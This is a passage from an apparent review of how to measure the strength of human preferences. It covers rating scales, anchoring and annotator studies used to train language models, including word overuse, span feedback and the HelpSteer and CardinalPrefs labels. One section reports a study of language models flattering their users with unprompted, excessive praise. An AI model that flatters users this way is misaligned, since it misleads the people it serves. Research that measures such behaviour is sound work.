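Magnitude estimates might still be worth having if they contained finer information than ordinary ratings. To test this, Weskott and Fanselow, in *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, had people judge the same German sentences by different methods. Some sentences had the usual order, as in "that the president has received the sheik", and others put the object before the subject, which German allows but which sounds less natural. They then calculated how much of the variation in the judgments was due to word order rather than noise.

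In their first experiment the figure was between 95% and 98% whether people gave magnitude estimates, ratings from 1 to 7, or a plain "acceptable" or "unacceptable". In the third, which compared three word orders, magnitude estimates and seven-point ratings did equally well when the researchers averaged over people. When they looked at differences between the 24 participants, word order explained 79.3% of the variation in the ratings but only 54.4% of the variation in the magnitude estimates, because the freedom to use any number had mostly added noise.

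Coarse questions don't by themselves prevent a researcher from measuring fine differences, but they require more answers. The average of four yes-or-no judgments, for example, can take five different values.

*Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) compared more methods by testing the same people twice. The most stable scores came from ordinary rating scales and from applying Thurstone's model to people's choices between randomly paired sentences. Both methods also needed smaller samples than the others.

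The two sets of scores agreed, which is better evidence for an interval scale than stability alone. The rating scale gives people a fixed row of points, while the Thurstone method gives them no scale, so the agreement suggests that the points did not create the spacing. It isn't conclusive, because scores can correlate strongly even when their spacing differs. For example, the numbers from 1 to 7 have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares, although the gaps between the squares grow from 3 to 13. According to Dillon and Wagers (2019), in *Approaching gradience in acceptability with the tools of signal detection theory*, the order is what different methods dependably recover, so a type of sentence that scores higher than another by one method generally does by the others too.

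Of the judgments researchers have tested in this way, acceptability is the most similar to preference between wordings. In both cases people react to a string of words, small changes in wording can matter, and there is no physical quantity to check the answers against. Since ratio judgments failed for acceptability and simple choices worked, there is good reason to distrust a reader who says that "take" is three times as good as "ingested", and to ask readers for simple choices instead.

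The encouraging results apply less well to preferences between phrasings. Speakers of a language largely share its grammar, so they agree about which sentences sound wrong. They have no shared standard for choosing between acceptable phrasings such as "Store below 25°C" and "Keep below 25°C". Many of the contrasts linguists study are also large, while an editor often wants to know about small ones. People can judge whether a sentence sounds natural in isolation, but their preferences usually depend on what the text is for. A reader may find "Sure!" and "Of course." equally acceptable as English but care a great deal which one appears in a letter of condolence.

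### How the surroundings change the number

Even a person who uses numbers consistently may give a different number when the other items in the questionnaire change. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a simple account of this in the 1960s, called range–frequency theory. It treats a rating as a compromise between two things: where an item lies between the worst and the best items on the list, and what share of the other items it beats. If the two count equally,

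rating = ½ × (position in the range) + ½ × (position in the order).

Imagine that a reader's underlying liking for six wordings is 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10. A second questionnaire keeps the wordings at 0, 4, 6 and 10, but replaces the other two with wordings at 4.5 and 5.5. The theory predicts these ratings out of 10 for the wordings at 4 and 6:

| Questionnaire | Underlying liking | Position in the range | Position in the order | Rating |
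| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5 |
| First | 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7 |
| Second | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Second | 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7 |

The gap between the two ratings doubles from 2 to 4, although the reader likes both wordings just as much as before. Parducci found similar effects well beyond laboratory judgments of lights and tones. For example, students judged the same misdeeds more leniently when the rest of the list contained worse ones.

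Some psychologists hoped to avoid the problem by dropping the reference stimulus and asking people for an "absolute" number that felt right for each item. Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, tried this with triangles of very different sizes and found that the estimates still depended on context.

According to range–frequency theory, ratings don't directly show how much people like things. But the theory does include underlying likings, here 4 and 6, and a researcher who knows what else was on the list can try to work back to them. Parducci also found that crowding has less effect when people have many response categories. Asking for ratings from 0 to 100 may therefore help, even if nobody can distinguish a 63 from a 64.

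### Anchors and prices

An irrelevant number can change the prices people say they would pay, as well as their ratings. In an experiment that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described in 2003, students said whether they would buy each of several products, such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories, for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay for each. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered about $16.

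Their answers still made sense relative to one another. Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and his co-authors called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". People may not know what something is worth to them in dollars, but once they have settled on one price, they choose other prices that are consistent with it.

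How much harm this does depends on what the researcher wants to know. If an anchor doubled every price a reader gave, her preference for "take" over "ingested" would still be four times her preference for "store" over "keep", because the anchor would have changed only the unit. But the researcher could not compare her prices with another reader's, since the two might have started from different anchors. An anchor might instead add 10 cents to every price, which would change the ratios too.

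Later experiments found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that random anchors had little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, which measured how much people wanted to be paid to listen to unpleasant noises, and found a considerably smaller effect. So the threefold difference for the keyboard is probably not typical. There is still reason to expect anchors to matter more for wordings than for keyboards, because people have experience buying keyboards but almost none putting a price on words.

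### Whether people only compare

In 2006, Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown went further and proposed that people have no stored values. In their theory, decision by sampling, a person judges an option by comparing it with a few similar ones, from memory or from what is in front of her, and counting how many it beats. Each comparison yields only "better" or "worse". If a reader thinks of four other ways to phrase an instruction and "Take one tablet a day with food" beats three of them, its value at that moment is 0.75. Its value would be 0.25 if she happened to think of better phrasings and it beat only one of the four.

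If this is correct, asking the question more carefully will not uncover a hidden intensity, because the question produces the value. The theory also fits Parducci's finding that crowding matters, since adding wordings between two others increases the number of wordings that the higher one beats and the lower one doesn't.

The range half of Parducci's formula is harder to explain by counting wins. Making the best item on a list much better leaves every item's rank unchanged, so the count of wins should not change, yet ratings respond to the range. The loudness experiments are also hard to explain this way. A listener who could tell only which of two sounds was louder would seem to have no reason to reach the same level by doubling and then tripling as by tripling and then doubling, particularly when the steps are mixed in with many other trials.

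The theory still allows values to be fairly stable. Stewart and his co-authors argued that the samples people draw from memory reflect the world they live in. For example, small sums of money are much more common than large ones, so adding $10 to $20 moves it past many more remembered amounts than adding $10 to $2,000 does. This reproduces the familiar finding that additional money matters less to people who have more of it. A reader's memory of other texts could steady her preferences between wordings in the same way. A pharmacist and a novelist would then dislike "ingested" to different but fairly stable degrees, and either might come to dislike it more or less after a few years of reading something else.

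## Studies of what readers prefer within a text

The experiments so far mostly asked people about words in lists or about single sentences. A developer who trains a model on people's judgments needs to know how much a word matters in a longer text, where a reader may hardly notice it. To study this, some researchers show readers two versions of a text with different words and ask which is better. Others give readers one text and ask them to mark the parts they like, dislike or think are wrong.

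### Two versions of an abstract

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". One explanation is that the annotators who compared responses during training slightly preferred those containing them. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested this in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct, and had each write the rest. Meta trained only Instruct on human preferences. Instruct used the verb "underscore" about 125 times per million words, against 4 for Base, and "nuanced" about 51 times, against 0.6. Meta also trained Instruct in other ways, such as to follow instructions, so human preferences may not explain the whole difference.

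Juzek and Ward then had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords. They scored each version by the promoted words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had grown more between Base and Instruct. They discarded any version that contained one of the 21 most notorious words, including "delve", because readers might recognise them as signs of AI writing. For 30 of the abstracts, they kept the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring versions, each about 105 words long.

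They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers whom AI companies often hire as annotators, and asked which version of each abstract they preferred overall. After removing people who failed attention checks or answered implausibly fast, they had 4,039 ratings. Readers chose the version with more promoted words 52.4% of the time and the other version 47.6% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a gap of

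d = ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.10.

A gap of 1 would have meant a split of 73 to 27. The gap of 0.10 reflects all the promoted words in an abstract, so any one word probably accounts for less. Part of the gap may also come from other differences, such as sentence structure or emphasis, because Instruct generated the two versions separately. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no clear pattern of such differences, but they could not rule them out.

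### How sure the 52.4% is

Juzek and Ward's main test gave a chi-square value of 9.4. Chance would produce a value that large in only about two of every thousand experiments. But the test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, when they came from about 210 people judging the same 30 pairs. If one abstract happens to be better written than its partner, all of the pair's 135 or so ratings will be more likely to favor it.

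They also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave the same average, 0.524, with a z-score of 33.2. That looks overwhelming, but it is simply 0.524 divided by its standard error, so it appears to test whether readers chose the promoted words more than 0% of the time. The comparison that matters is with 50%:

- Standard error: 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.0158
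- z-score against 50%: (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5

Chance alone would produce a z-score at least this far from zero about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is 49.3% to 55.5%, or −0.03 to 0.22 as a Bradley–Terry gap. Recruiting more readers would hardly narrow this interval. In the model, the preference varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so an average over 30 pairs would still have a standard error of about 1.4 points however many people rated them.

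The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that readers slightly preferred the promoted words in these 30 pairs, but weak evidence that they would do so in new pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that even a preference too slight to notice in any one comparison becomes entrenched when training repeats it across many. If they are right, a model can greatly overuse a word that people only slightly prefer, so the amount of overuse does not measure the strength of the preference.

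### Words that put readers off

Growth in a word's use may not reflect how much readers like it. The use of "nuanced" grew more than that of any other word between Base and Instruct, yet readers chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Judging from the averages, there were about eight pairs with "nuanced" in the high-scoring abstract. Juzek and Ward noticed the reversal after the experiment and caution that it needs more data.

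The reversal also casts doubt on the scoring. Base produced "nuanced" about once in 2.3 million words, so the word's recorded growth of more than 8,000% depends on roughly one occurrence. That growth figure meant a single "nuanced" added 8.3 points to an abstract's score, more than the high-scoring abstracts' average total of 7.2. The pairs whose scores differed most were the ones in which readers preferred the low-scoring version.

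In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 write pairs of abstracts, one with at least three overused words and one with none, and showed them to 201 people in India. The 607 usable ratings showed no significant preference overall. When one abstract's first sentence contained "delve", about 58% of ratings favoured the other abstract. In the remaining pairs, about 52% favoured the abstract with the overused words, which is close to the later result but could easily be due to chance. A researcher would need about 3,400 independent ratings to have a good chance of detecting a preference that small.

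Juzek and Ward had not planned to separate the "delve" pairs, and they concede that forcing words into an abstract can spoil it. An abstract that has to use "surpasses" where the word doesn't fit will be worse whether or not readers like the word. They suspect, though, that some readers had learned to associate "delve" with AI. If so, those readers were reacting to what the word suggested about the author, much as people who dislike "moist" seem to react to its associations.

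Associations like this can change within a few years. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tracked "delve" in unscripted podcasts. In science and technology podcasts, its use rose to about 44% above the expected level in the second year after ChatGPT's release, then fell to about 15% below it. The fall began around when the public came to see the word as a mark of AI writing. "Delve" was also at or near the top of the list of words that early GPT models favoured, but GPT-5 favoured it much less. This evidence covers only one word in one family of models, so the overuse of other words may have continued.

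Preferences between words can also shift within minutes. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which referred to an object by one of two names, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. When people had to choose between the two names after the game and a few unrelated tasks, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. That is a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.53, five times the gap between Juzek and Ward's abstracts. The comparison is loose, because naming an object is easier and less noisy than judging an abstract. Still, if twelve rounds of a game can shift a choice between words this far, the annotators' reading that week could easily explain a gap of 0.10.

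### Marking what they like and dislike

In these experiments readers judged whole abstracts, and the researchers inferred which words had affected their judgments. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked readers to highlight what they liked or disliked themselves. The readers imagined that they had asked an AI assistant a question, then read two long answers that Llama had based on a document such as a news article or a restaurant review. They ticked the reasons for their highlights from a list (for example, that a passage was too wordy or stated a useful fact) and chose the better answer.

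The 277 annotated answers contain 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones, which together cover about 115,000 words, or about 80 words each. Annotators could mark a single imprecise word, but they typically marked something closer to a paragraph, so the dataset provides less evidence about words and phrases than the term "span" suggests.

A mark also shows only whether the annotator liked or disliked something, not how strongly. An annotator who slightly disliked a clumsy phrase and strongly disliked a false claim would mark both the same way. Unmarked text is even harder to interpret, because the annotator might have been indifferent to it, mildly pleased by it or finished with marking. Nine dislikes for every like could mean that the answers were poor, or that people notice faults more readily than merits.

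CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators mark the same 100 items and measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was a moderate 0.47 for the choice between two answers, but agreement was negligible for exact spans and the reasons attached to them.

CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this is not real disagreement. They had not asked annotators to mark every good and bad passage, and an annotator might well endorse another's mark if shown it. This is a fair defence, but it leaves open whether the annotators shared any preferences at this level. Researchers could find out by showing each annotator the passages that the others had marked, without revealing whether the marks were positive or negative, and asking whether they liked or disliked each one.

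The marks did help with training. CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama rewrite each answer one disliked span at a time, from left to right, and trained a model to prefer each version to the one before it. They had four people compare answers from several models and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The new model scored 1634, and a model trained on ordinary choices between two answers scored 1465, which implies that the new model would win about 73% of comparisons between the two. The 95% interval for the difference was wide, from 4 to 247 points.

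The comparison tests the marks and the rewriting together, because the new model learned from rewritten answers that were often better than anything Llama had produced at first, while the other model learned only from Llama's original answers. So the result is good evidence that a rewriter can use disliked spans to decide what to fix. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how much each rewrite improves an answer without asking a judge. They are not even sure that every step is an improvement, because a half-revised answer may be inconsistent in style, just as "favorite colour" is inconsistent in spelling.

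### Errors and edits in earlier work

An earlier study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), collected this kind of feedback by having workers mark faults in answers to questions, namely irrelevant or repetitive passages and factual errors. When two workers marked the same 300 answers, they seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error. But they agreed on whether there was irrelevant or repetitive text in 83% of clause-sized pieces, and on whether there was a factual error in 92% of sentences. About half of the clause-sized pieces in the training data contained a fault, so guessing would have produced only about 50% agreement on them.

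Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models on clauses and sentences. They also discarded marks for irrelevance or repetition that covered fewer than five words, because they found that most of them contained very little information or came from workers being very strict. Their method outperformed training on whole-answer preferences, but they had already discarded the marks closest to the level of single words.

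An edit should reveal more than a mark, because comparing the two versions isolates the words that changed. If a reader judged both versions, the difference between the judgments would measure the value of a phrase in its context. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed asking annotators to edit a poor response as little as possible. In their experiment, however, the language model Claude 2 made the edits, and Xu and colleagues assumed that every edit was an improvement. Claude also judged the results, preferring the model trained with their method to a fixed reference model 51.6% of the time, and a conventionally trained model to the same reference 46.5% of the time. One step of the training method also assumes separability, meaning that the unedited words keep their value when the words around them change.

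### Disagreeing about place, sign and degree

Suppose several people read the leaflet's clumsy sentence, "One tablet should be ingested daily in conjunction with food." One marks "ingested", another marks "in conjunction with", and a third marks the entire sentence. They disagree about where the problem is, though they may all dislike the sentence equally. A pharmacist might like "ingested" because it sounds professional, and so disagree with the others about whether the word is good or bad. Two people who both dislike "ingested" can still disagree about how bad it is, if one finds it slightly stiff and the other thinks it will confuse patients. Any of these disagreements could produce a low agreement figure. If people disagree about where the problem is, a developer can use larger units of text, as Wu and colleagues did, but this doesn't help if they disagree about whether the wording is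 good or bad.

Translation research has the most data on where the problems in a text are and how serious they are, because professional annotators routinely mark the errors in a translation and label each one as major or minor. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared three independent rounds of annotation for translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. They measured agreement with the F1 score. For two annotators, this is twice the number of matching spans divided by the total number of spans they marked. If each person marks ten spans and five of them match, F1 is 0.5.

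F1 averaged 0.51 over the pairs of rounds. Even though two spans counted as a match if they shared a single character, about half of one annotator's marks had no counterpart in the other's.

When the two spans also had to have the same severity, F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. These figures combine disagreement about location with disagreement about severity, because an error that only one annotator marked lowers F1 as much as an error that the two rated differently. Minor errors were more common, so the F1 for both severities together must lie between 0.33 and about 0.39, which is 65% to 76% of 0.51. So when two annotators marked overlapping spans, they gave them the same severity roughly two thirds to three quarters of the time. With only two severities, random labels would match at least half the time. Disagreement about location lowered F1 more, but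 the annotators were not very consistent about severity either.

Agreement was low on the faults closest to matters of taste. F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.36 for omissions, but 0.19 for awkward phrasing, 0.07 for wording inappropriate to its context and zero for register (level of formality). Differences in taste can't fully explain the low agreement, because F1 was also only 0.18 for grammar and 0.14 for spelling. Rare faults are harder to match, but rarity doesn't explain the low score for awkward phrasing, which was one of the most common faults. The editor's doubts about "ingested" would probably fall under awkward phrasing or register.

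Almaghout and colleagues found even lower agreement in a newer dataset with 14 language pairs and a simpler scheme: 0.45 for overlap, 0.32 for major errors and 0.23 for minor ones. Annotators agreed very closely on the overall scores for one pair, English to Egyptian Arabic. However, most of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions said to give zero to a translation in the wrong variety. The instructions had already determined most of these scores, so the agreement isn't evidence that the annotators felt equally strongly.

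People can also agree that a problem exists without agreeing on how far it extends. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), Al Sikaiti and Kochmar had four annotators mark writing problems in the parts of research papers that discuss earlier work. For missing connections between one cited paper and the next, the annotators' spans matched fairly well, with an F1 of 0.69. Word-by-word kappa was only 0.33, so they often marked the same area but disagreed about where it began and ended. For citation format, where conventions define the mistakes, word-by-word kappa was 0.83, although the F1 for spans was just 0.49. These figures come from ten documents, which is too few for fine comparisons between categories.

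### Rating the strength of praise

People can agree much better about degree when the researcher chooses the units and defines the scale. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) studied how language models flatter their users. Two of the researchers rated 1,909 sentences from models' responses. They decided whether each sentence praised the user and, if so, whether it praised the person, the reasoning or the result. They then judged how strong the praise was by best–worst scaling, picking the strongest and weakest of four sentences at a time. Their intensity ratings correlated at 0.78.

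Several features of the design made agreement easier. The text was already split into sentences, so the raters didn't have to decide where praise began or ended. The guidelines also determined much of the ranking. "Yes, that's correct" counts as weak praise because it only acknowledges a fact, and "That's a brilliant and sophisticated observation" counts as strong praise because it is unprompted. Both raters belonged to the team that wrote the guidelines. The reported correlation covers all 1,909 sentences, so part of it may reflect agreement about which sentences contained no praise. Best–worst scores are also better evidence of how sentences rank than of how much they differ in strength of praise.

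More importantly, the intensity of praise is how strong the praise in a sentence seems, and the guidelines kept this separate from whether the praise was deserved. A reader may rate "brilliant and sophisticated" as very strong praise and find it irritating for that reason. The soldiers at Fort Hood faced the same ambiguity.

The main studies divide along this line:

| Study | What people judged | Preference or perceived property | Did they grade its degree? |
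| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juzek and Ward | which abstract is better | preference | no |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | passages they like or dislike | preference | no |
| Wu and colleagues | faults in an answer | perceived property | no |
| Almaghout and colleagues | errors in a translation | perceived property | yes, major or minor |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | strength of praise | perceived property | yes, by comparison |

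Some people stated preferences without grading them, and others gave grades, but for something other than a preference. The correlation of 0.78 therefore can't replace the missing figure for how well people agree on how much they like a phrase.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also collected a judgment closer to preference, which was whether the praise in a response was excessive for that user and that contribution. Two of the researchers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.74. They then asked two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years of teaching experience, to make the same judgment with a definition of praise but no guidelines on how much was too much. Kappa was 0.58 between the teachers and averaged 0.45 between a teacher and the researchers. The teachers clearly recognised excessive praise, but some of the researchers' agreement seems to have come from their shared standard. Annotators who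 judge wording for a developer also work from guidelines, so high agreement among them may partly reflect the developer's rules rather than the strength of their own preferences.

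## Strength labels on whole responses

Annotators have rarely graded how much they prefer one phrase to another, but they have graded preferences between whole responses many thousands of times. The chip maker NVIDIA has published two large collections of such grades. For the first, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators read a prompt and two responses and chose one of these labels:

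| | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Annotators could reject both responses as invalid, but they could not call a tie. Wang and colleagues wanted them to look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice.

The numbers are only codes, so the steps between them need not be equal. The labels could still be useful as an ordinal scale of preference intensity if people use them consistently.

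### Repeating the judgment after three days

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of these judgments without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | 95% interval |
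| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 75% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is very small. If people were equally consistent whichever label they used, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about one time in six. Even that calculation assumes the 75 judgments are independent, but one or two erratic people out of the ten could account for much of the inconsistency.

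Participants could also answer "about the same", and a change from "slightly better" to a tie counted as inconsistent. About 18% of the study's main judgments were ties. If participants had answered at random the second time, choosing ties at that rate, they would have repeated their first preference about 41% of the time. The "slightly better" judgments therefore probably contain a little information.

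The count ignored changes in strength, so someone who said "much better" the first time and "slightly better" three days later counted as consistent if she preferred the same answer both times. The experiment therefore measured how well a strength label predicts a person's next choice, but did not measure how often she would give the same label again.

### Agreement before and after filtering

Three to five people labeled each pair of responses in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. A disagreement between −3 and 3 therefore counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1. This weighting treats the labels as evenly spaced, but nobody has shown that they are.

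Kappa was a moderate 0.489 for the raw labels. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels closest to one another, and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.843, and removing pairs whose average label rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. They took this as a sign of good reliability.

Filtering like this would produce high agreement from almost any labels. If three annotators ignored the text and each picked one of the six labels at random, the filter would remove most pairs. In the remaining pairs, either all three annotators would favour the same response or their labels would be a mixture of −1s and 1s. Weighted kappa for these pairs is about 0.83, or about 0.86 without the mixtures. The published figures of 0.843 and 0.878 are barely higher.

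With five valid labels, the filter can't remove a pair, because at least three annotators always favour the same response and labels on the same side are never more than two points apart. If three annotators call the first response much better and two call the second much better, the filtered data will contain only the three labels for the first response, which agree perfectly.

This may be a sensible way to clean training data because it removes careless answers. But it also removes real disagreement, so the raw figure of 0.489 is a much better guide to how well people agree. It still combines disagreement about which response is better with disagreement about how much better it is, so it doesn't show how closely people who prefer the same response agree on strength.

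The HelpSteer2 annotators had rated each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing the two. The difference between the ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength label, and 93.4% of pairs with a strong preference had ratings three or four points apart. The annotators used the two scales consistently, but they had given the ratings moments earlier and may have tried to match them. The comparison was also finer than the ratings, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs where both had the same helpfulness score. These results don't show that either scale has equal steps, because two scales with the same distortion would correlate just as well.

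Different groups of annotators seem to use the labels differently in NVIDIA's second collection, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It contains over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. One company supplied the annotators for general, scientific and programming questions, and their overall labels clustered around "better" for one response or the other. Another company supplied the annotators for questions in languages other than English, and their overall labels clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to make strong judgments, or that the second group may have had easier prompts, on which the responses differed less. If the first explanation is right, a developer who pools the labels will mistake the effects of that training for stronger preferences.

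### Whether strong labels predict agreement

Khorasani and colleagues checked the HelpSteer3 labels by setting aside one annotator at a time. When the remaining annotators all favoured the same response, the researchers averaged the strength of their labels and looked at whether the held-out annotator favoured it too.

| Average strength of the other labels | Labels set aside | Agreed about the winner |
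| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The two figures of 100% follow from how NVIDIA filtered the data, and would be the same even if strong labels predicted nothing. NVIDIA filtered HelpSteer3 the same way as HelpSteer2, releasing at most three individual labels for each pair and removing the pair if those labels spanned more than two points. If one annotator chose 2, an opposing label would have to be −1 or lower, which is at least three points away. A label of "better" or "much better" therefore never appears beside a vote for the other response.

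A disagreement can pass the filter only when both of the other annotators said "slightly better". The top row's average strength of 1.229 implies that about 1,750 of its 3,236 cases were of this kind. All of the roughly 118 disagreements must be among them, so agreement in these cases was about 93%. Even this figure is too high, because the filter removed every case in which the third annotator called the other response "better" or "much better".

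Khorasani and colleagues set criteria for success in advance, including higher agreement for strong labels than for weak ones. With this filter, the difference could not be negative. A fair test would need to include the labels that the filter removed.

Khorasani and colleagues say that the labels are relevant to how reproducible a preference is, but that the audit does not establish that the labels are equally spaced. It also cannot distinguish a large preference from an ordinary one on a prompt that people find easy to judge.

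### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum wanted labels with a meaningful unit, partly because they had proved that rankings alone can't always identify the best model, so they asked for willingness to pay. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 comparisons of chatbot responses. The five labelers were a mix of undergraduates and freelancers who had labeled such text before. They ranked the two responses and entered the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse. The labelers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than ranking alone.

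Some of the numbers in the final dataset don't represent money. Whitfill and Slocum also tried giving a reference improvement the value 1 and having labelers value other improvements relative to it. This second procedure is magnitude estimation, which has the known problem that people asked for ratios often seem to report differences.

Whitfill and Slocum checked the labels in three ways. First, they rescaled each labeler's numbers and looked at the combined distribution. It had a single peak and thin tails, which they took as a sign that the labelers' numbers combined well. But if five people's numbers have the same spread after rescaling, their combined distribution can easily have one peak even if the numbers mean different things to each person.

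They also found that the distribution was more peaked than a logistic curve, and considered this evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But that model describes choices, and it predicts the dollar amounts people name only if those amounts are proportional to the noisy impressions behind their choices. A labeler who never enters more than a few dollars will produce a distribution with thin tails, however she would choose between responses.

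For the second check, they randomly drew one example with a high value and one with a low value. In the high example, a labeler gave 6.34 for replacing the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a real answer to a question about data structures. In the low one, a labeler gave 0.13 for replacing an adequate explanation of "nuclear family" with a slightly more formal and informative one. The order is sensible, but taken literally, the values mean that the first improvement is worth about 49 improvements like the second, and nobody asked the labelers whether they would accept that trade.

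#### The 55.92% lower error

In a third check, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model to predict the stated values. They trained another with direct preference optimization, using only which response the labeler preferred. On held-out pairs, they compared the gap between each model's scores for the two responses with the stated value. The average squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on the values. They argue that the two models' errors would have been similar if the values had been pure noise, or if ordinary choices had already captured the strength of preferences.

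One model had trained on the quantity in the test and the other had never seen it, so the first had a large advantage whatever the values meant, partly because it could learn how widely to spread its predictions. Suppose the stated values average zero, because the better response comes second as often as first, and have a standard deviation of 1. A model that predicts a gap of zero for every pair then has an average squared error of 1. A model whose predictions have the same mean and spread as the values, but are unrelated to them, has an error of 2. The model that always predicts zero has 50% less error, although it has learned nothing about any pair.

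This may partly explain the lower error. Whitfill and Slocum scaled the stated values to have the same spread as Bradley–Terry scores, and in their main training run on this dataset both kinds of model favoured the better response in only about 51–52% of held-out pairs. The lower error could still reflect some real information about strength. They could check this by reporting how well each model's gaps correlate with the stated values, or by comparing the errors with that of a model that always predicts the average.

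#### Hypothetical money and rescaled labelers

The labelers didn't have to pay the sums they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite a frequent finding in experimental economics that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly. Exaggerating every sum by the same factor would do no harm, but labelers may exaggerate more for some improvements than for others. Naming a large sum for accurate medical advice sounds responsible, while naming one for a pleasant tone might seem frivolous. The labelers earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another, so they also had some reason to guess what the others would say. Arbitrary anchors may have affected their sums too.

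To put the labelers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's values by that person's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all of a person's utilities by a constant leaves her preferences the same. The theorem requires the constant to be the same for every prompt. But each comparison in the training data had only one labeler, so they divided by different numbers for prompts with different labelers.

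Suppose one labeler sees medical questions and values three improvements at $2, $10 and $18, while another sees small talk and values three improvements at 2, 10 and 18 cents. Rescaling makes their values identical, which erases the difference in importance between medicine and small talk, the kind of difference that asking about money was meant to capture. If Whitfill and Slocum assigned the prompts at random, the labelers probably saw similar mixtures and the problem would be much smaller. The rescaling would then assume only that all five people cared equally about getting better answers.

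Having several people value the same comparisons could help settle this. Whitfill and Slocum checked consistency between labelers on a small separate set and found about 67% agreement. People commonly agree about that often on which response is better, so the figure is weak evidence that they would name similar sums.

### Response times and reading behaviour

Some researchers try to infer the strength of a preference from annotators' behaviour instead of asking for it. Response time is the most obvious signal, because people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, a person accumulates noisy evidence until the balance in favour of one option reaches a threshold. The closer two responses are in quality, the longer this tends to take and the more likely the person is to choose the worse one.

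An annotator may also be slow because the text is long, because she reads carefully or because she has taken a break. To study this process more closely, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of responses so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each pair. They agreed only modestly about which response was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

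People who disagreed with each other had read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for people who agreed. They were also more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. Both differences are consistent with close calls taking longer, but the difference in speed is only about 7%, which is too small to infer much about a single judgment.

Annotators reread part of the text in about half of all trials, most often the response they went on to choose. Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed, so it was not in itself a sign of doubt. De Langis and colleagues suggest that many were confirming a decision. They did not ask annotators how strong their preferences were, so they connected reading behaviour with agreement but did not test its connection with intensity. Two annotators can disagree because both are nearly indifferent, or because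 each strongly prefers a different response.

### Using only the order of the signals

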